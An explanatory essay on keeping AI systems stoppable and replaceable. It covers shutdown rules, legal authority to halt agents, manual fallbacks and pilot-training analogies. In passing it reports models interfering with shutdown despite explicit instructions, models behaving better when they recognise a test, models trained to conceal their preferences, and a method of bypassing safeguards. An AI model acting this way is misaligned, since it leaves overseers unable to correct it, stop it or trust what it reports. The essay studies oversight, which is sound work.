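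Perez notes that a shutdown rule helps only if the equipment around the system can cope safely when the system stops. An AI system that ran a hospital's ventilators could kill patients by obeying a shutdown order. Even with a flawless rule, people therefore need to be able to take over.

Models may not follow the rule. In the shutdown experiments, some interfered even after researchers had explicitly told them not to. Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it released the draft, according to THE Journal. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft builds into its products.

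The rule may also lose Microsoft customers. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems built for particular problems, without "high degrees of autonomy". If Gwern is right, customers will often prefer a rival's more autonomous agents, and Microsoft will have a financial reason to loosen its limits.

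### When a tool can deceive

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, thinks the word "tool" is part of the problem. On the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, he argued that developers who train a model to present itself as a mere tool with no internal states are training it to lie. He believes models this capable have formed their own opinions. He finds Anthropic's models more trustworthy because the company's written constitution describes a character for them, whereas he thinks OpenAI trains its models to hide their preferences. He also thinks people who call a model a tool may trust it too much, because they don't expect a tool to lie.

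His point about training is persuasive but limited. A model that consistently favours some answers has something like opinions in a thin behavioural sense, so rewarding it for denying this rewards a false statement. But a developer can stop rewarding the denial without treating the model as a creature. The model could instead say that it tends to favour certain answers and that nobody knows whether it feels anything. The constitution doesn't guarantee honesty either, because a model with a carefully written character can still describe itself falsely.

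People can learn that a tool misleads them and still use it as a tool, as pilots do with unreliable instruments. Unlike a faulty altimeter, however, some models behave better when they recognise a test. Anyone supervising such a model needs evidence beyond its influence, such as records stored where it can't change them.

Calling a system a "tool" therefore reasonably describes the authority people give it, but is a poor guide to whether it will be honest. Dennett's objection to humanlike touches needs a similar qualification, because a chatbot without an invented personality is less misleading, but one that has learned to conceal its tendencies is more so.

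### Keeping a working substitute

None of these measures gives people a way to manage once the machine is off. The simplest substitute is a second supplier. The US defence department replaced Claude within months because other companies sold comparable models. But two AI suppliers can rely on the same network provider, and their models can miss the same problems, so for the most important work people also need a method that doesn't use AI.

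Even a partial manual method can make a large difference. In the earlier example, a system might cause a harm of 1,000, and stopping it would mean losing 10 a day for 60 days. That total loss of 600 made stopping worthwhile only if the probability of disaster was above a threshold of 60%. If staff can do 70% of the work by hand, the daily loss falls to 3, the total to 180 and the threshold to 18%. Suppose investigators then put the probability of disaster at 30%. Staff with the manual method can stop the system and lose 180, whereas those without it do best to keep it running and accept an expected loss of 300.

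An owner may still decide that the manual method isn't worth maintaining. Suppose it costs 10 a year, and the system has a 1-in-50 chance each year of failing for 60 days. The method saves 420 in such a failure, or 8.4 a year on average, so an owner who considers only outages will scrap it. Suppose there is also a 1-in-50 chance each year of a warning like the one above. Being able to act on it saves 120 each time, or another 2.4 a year on average, which brings the total to 10.8 and makes the method worth keeping. But much of the harm prevented by acting on a warning would probably have fallen on other people, so the owner may not count the 2.4.

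### What airlines pay to keep pilots in practice

Airlines have long had to maintain their pilots' manual flying skills, even though an autopilot flies most of a typical journey, because the pilots must be able to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the crew stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

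Regulators therefore make pilots practise. European airline pilots take a check every six months, usually in a simulator, that includes coping with a failed engine. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration told American airlines to add simulator training in which pilots fly departures and arrivals by hand, deal with unreliable airspeed readings and recover from stalls. It estimated that the whole rule, including some other training, would cost the industry $274 million to $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million. The benefits are a forecast of crashes avoided, and serious crashes are so rare that one more or one fewer would change the figure a great deal.

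The psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots retain by having 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. In an earlier experiment, Casner's team (2013) found that pilots dealt well with emergencies that unfolded as in training, but less well when the same emergencies surprised them.

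Both results matter for AI, which mostly takes over thinking. A drill should make people work out what to do, not just carry out the steps by hand, and at least some drills should come without warning.

Most workplaces have no simulator, so they would have to switch off the real system. Netflix has done this for more than a decade with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to repair whatever breaks. A hospital could turn off its diagnostic software for a day and measure how well its doctors did without it.

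Some patients would be worse off when doctors practiced without AI. In the trials of colonoscopy software, doctors found adenomas in about 8 more patients per 100 when they used it. If a hospital got the same benefit and turned the software off one day in ten, its doctors would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000 overall. With X-rays and other scans, the hospital could avoid much of this loss by having doctors decide first, so they still get practice, and then using the software to catch what they missed.

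### Who may order an AI agent to stop

Even people who could manage without a system need someone with the authority to stop it. Perez, a law professor, examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and only three of those provide a way to stop an AI system in operation rather than, for example, suspend a service that uses it.

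| Place | Who can order or carry out a stop | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The company using a high-risk system must suspend its own use; national authorities can make suppliers withdraw a system | Reason to think that the system presents a risk; for authorities, also a breach of the rules |
| South Korea | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
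| Vietnam | The responsible state agency | A serious incident |
| China | Regulators, who can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the circumstances are serious |
| United States | Nobody, under federal AI law | None; a bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after certain incidents |

In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a method of bypassing safeguards, and Anthropic restored worldwide access on 1 July after training a filter to block it. Perez points out that hardly any law covers how a stopped system may return to service.

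The European rule leaves much of the judgment to the companies. A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it seems dangerous even when used as instructed, but the supplier writes the instructions and knows far more about the system. The law also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority has the power to press it.

Stopping an AI agent may require acting in more than one place. Perez lists six: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the model's owner shuts down the model, another computer may still carry out commands the model has already issued. If the operator cuts off one tool, the agent's program may switch to another. Cutting the power doesn't undo emails or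 payments the agent has already sent.

Perez had AI models from two rival companies classify 1,400 incidents from a public database to see how often anyone stops a harmful system. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 of them, and in about 80% of those nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means when dealing with physical harms or agents, and the legal authority when dealing with informational, economic and social harms.

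The 80% figure probably makes stopping a system look rarer than it is, because the database collects harms that happened and will miss many cases in which somebody stopped a system in time. The finding about legal authority is also partly a result of the method, which automatically classified deepfakes and other fabricated media as a legal gap.

Perez proposes that every company controlling one of the six places should have to maintain a way to stop the agent there, and should agree on a plan with the others before the agent goes into use. A public agency could order the companies to act to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, set conditions for restarting the agent, and expire unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. The companies affected could seek a prompt review. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to see the developer's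 evidence, since the developer has an interest in keeping the system running.

Some attempts to stop a machine will fail, so Perez also wants laws that limit the damage. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service when AI is interrupted, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Existing emergency planning rules don't require them to be able to do this without AI. Some actions, such as transferring money or deleting files, would take effect only after a delay in which a person could cancel them. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them.

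Physical equipment under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone could use. But people may not use it. Perez gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People are more likely to press a stop button if they have practised doing so, which is another argument for drills.

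### Why a safer tool invites more dependence

Keeping AI a tool can make dependence worse. The more reliable and obedient a system is, the more work people will give it and the less reason they will see to maintain an alternative. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Reliable automation gives its operators little practice, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill.

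Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year. People don't trust it, so they give it minor work and keep their old methods, and a failure costs them 50. Their expected loss is 5 a year. Engineers then reduce the chance of failure to 1%. People hand over everything and forget the old methods, so a failure now costs 1,000 and the expected loss is 10. The system has become ten times safer, but the expected loss from its failures has doubled. If people had kept a fallback that limited the damage to 200, the loss would have fallen to 2. (The better system also does more useful work, which may well be worth more than the extra loss.)

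A machine's obedience can have the same effect. A company that is certain its system will stop on command may never consider what its staff would do afterwards. After five years without a failure, its managers will probably question the budget for drills.

Measures that keep dependence reversible can also make machines harder to control. A company with two AI suppliers has two systems to check, and the backup may follow instructions less reliably. The company may also know less about the backup's faults because it uses the backup less.

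The two kinds of protection can also support each other. When a guardrail like Bengio and colleagues' blocks an agent, a person has to finish the job, which keeps at least a few people in practice. An organisation can set a strict threshold for blocking the agent if its staff can do this work comfortably. Otherwise, it will be tempted to loosen the threshold whenever the guardrail delays urgent work.

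Competition discourages this arrangement because a company that pays for drills and spare staff has higher costs than one that doesn't, and its service may look no better for years. If every hospital or bank had to meet the minimum-service rule that Perez proposes, keeping a fallback would put the careful ones at less of a disadvantage. Inspectors would still have to watch them work with the AI switched off, because a written plan doesn't show that anyone can carry it out.
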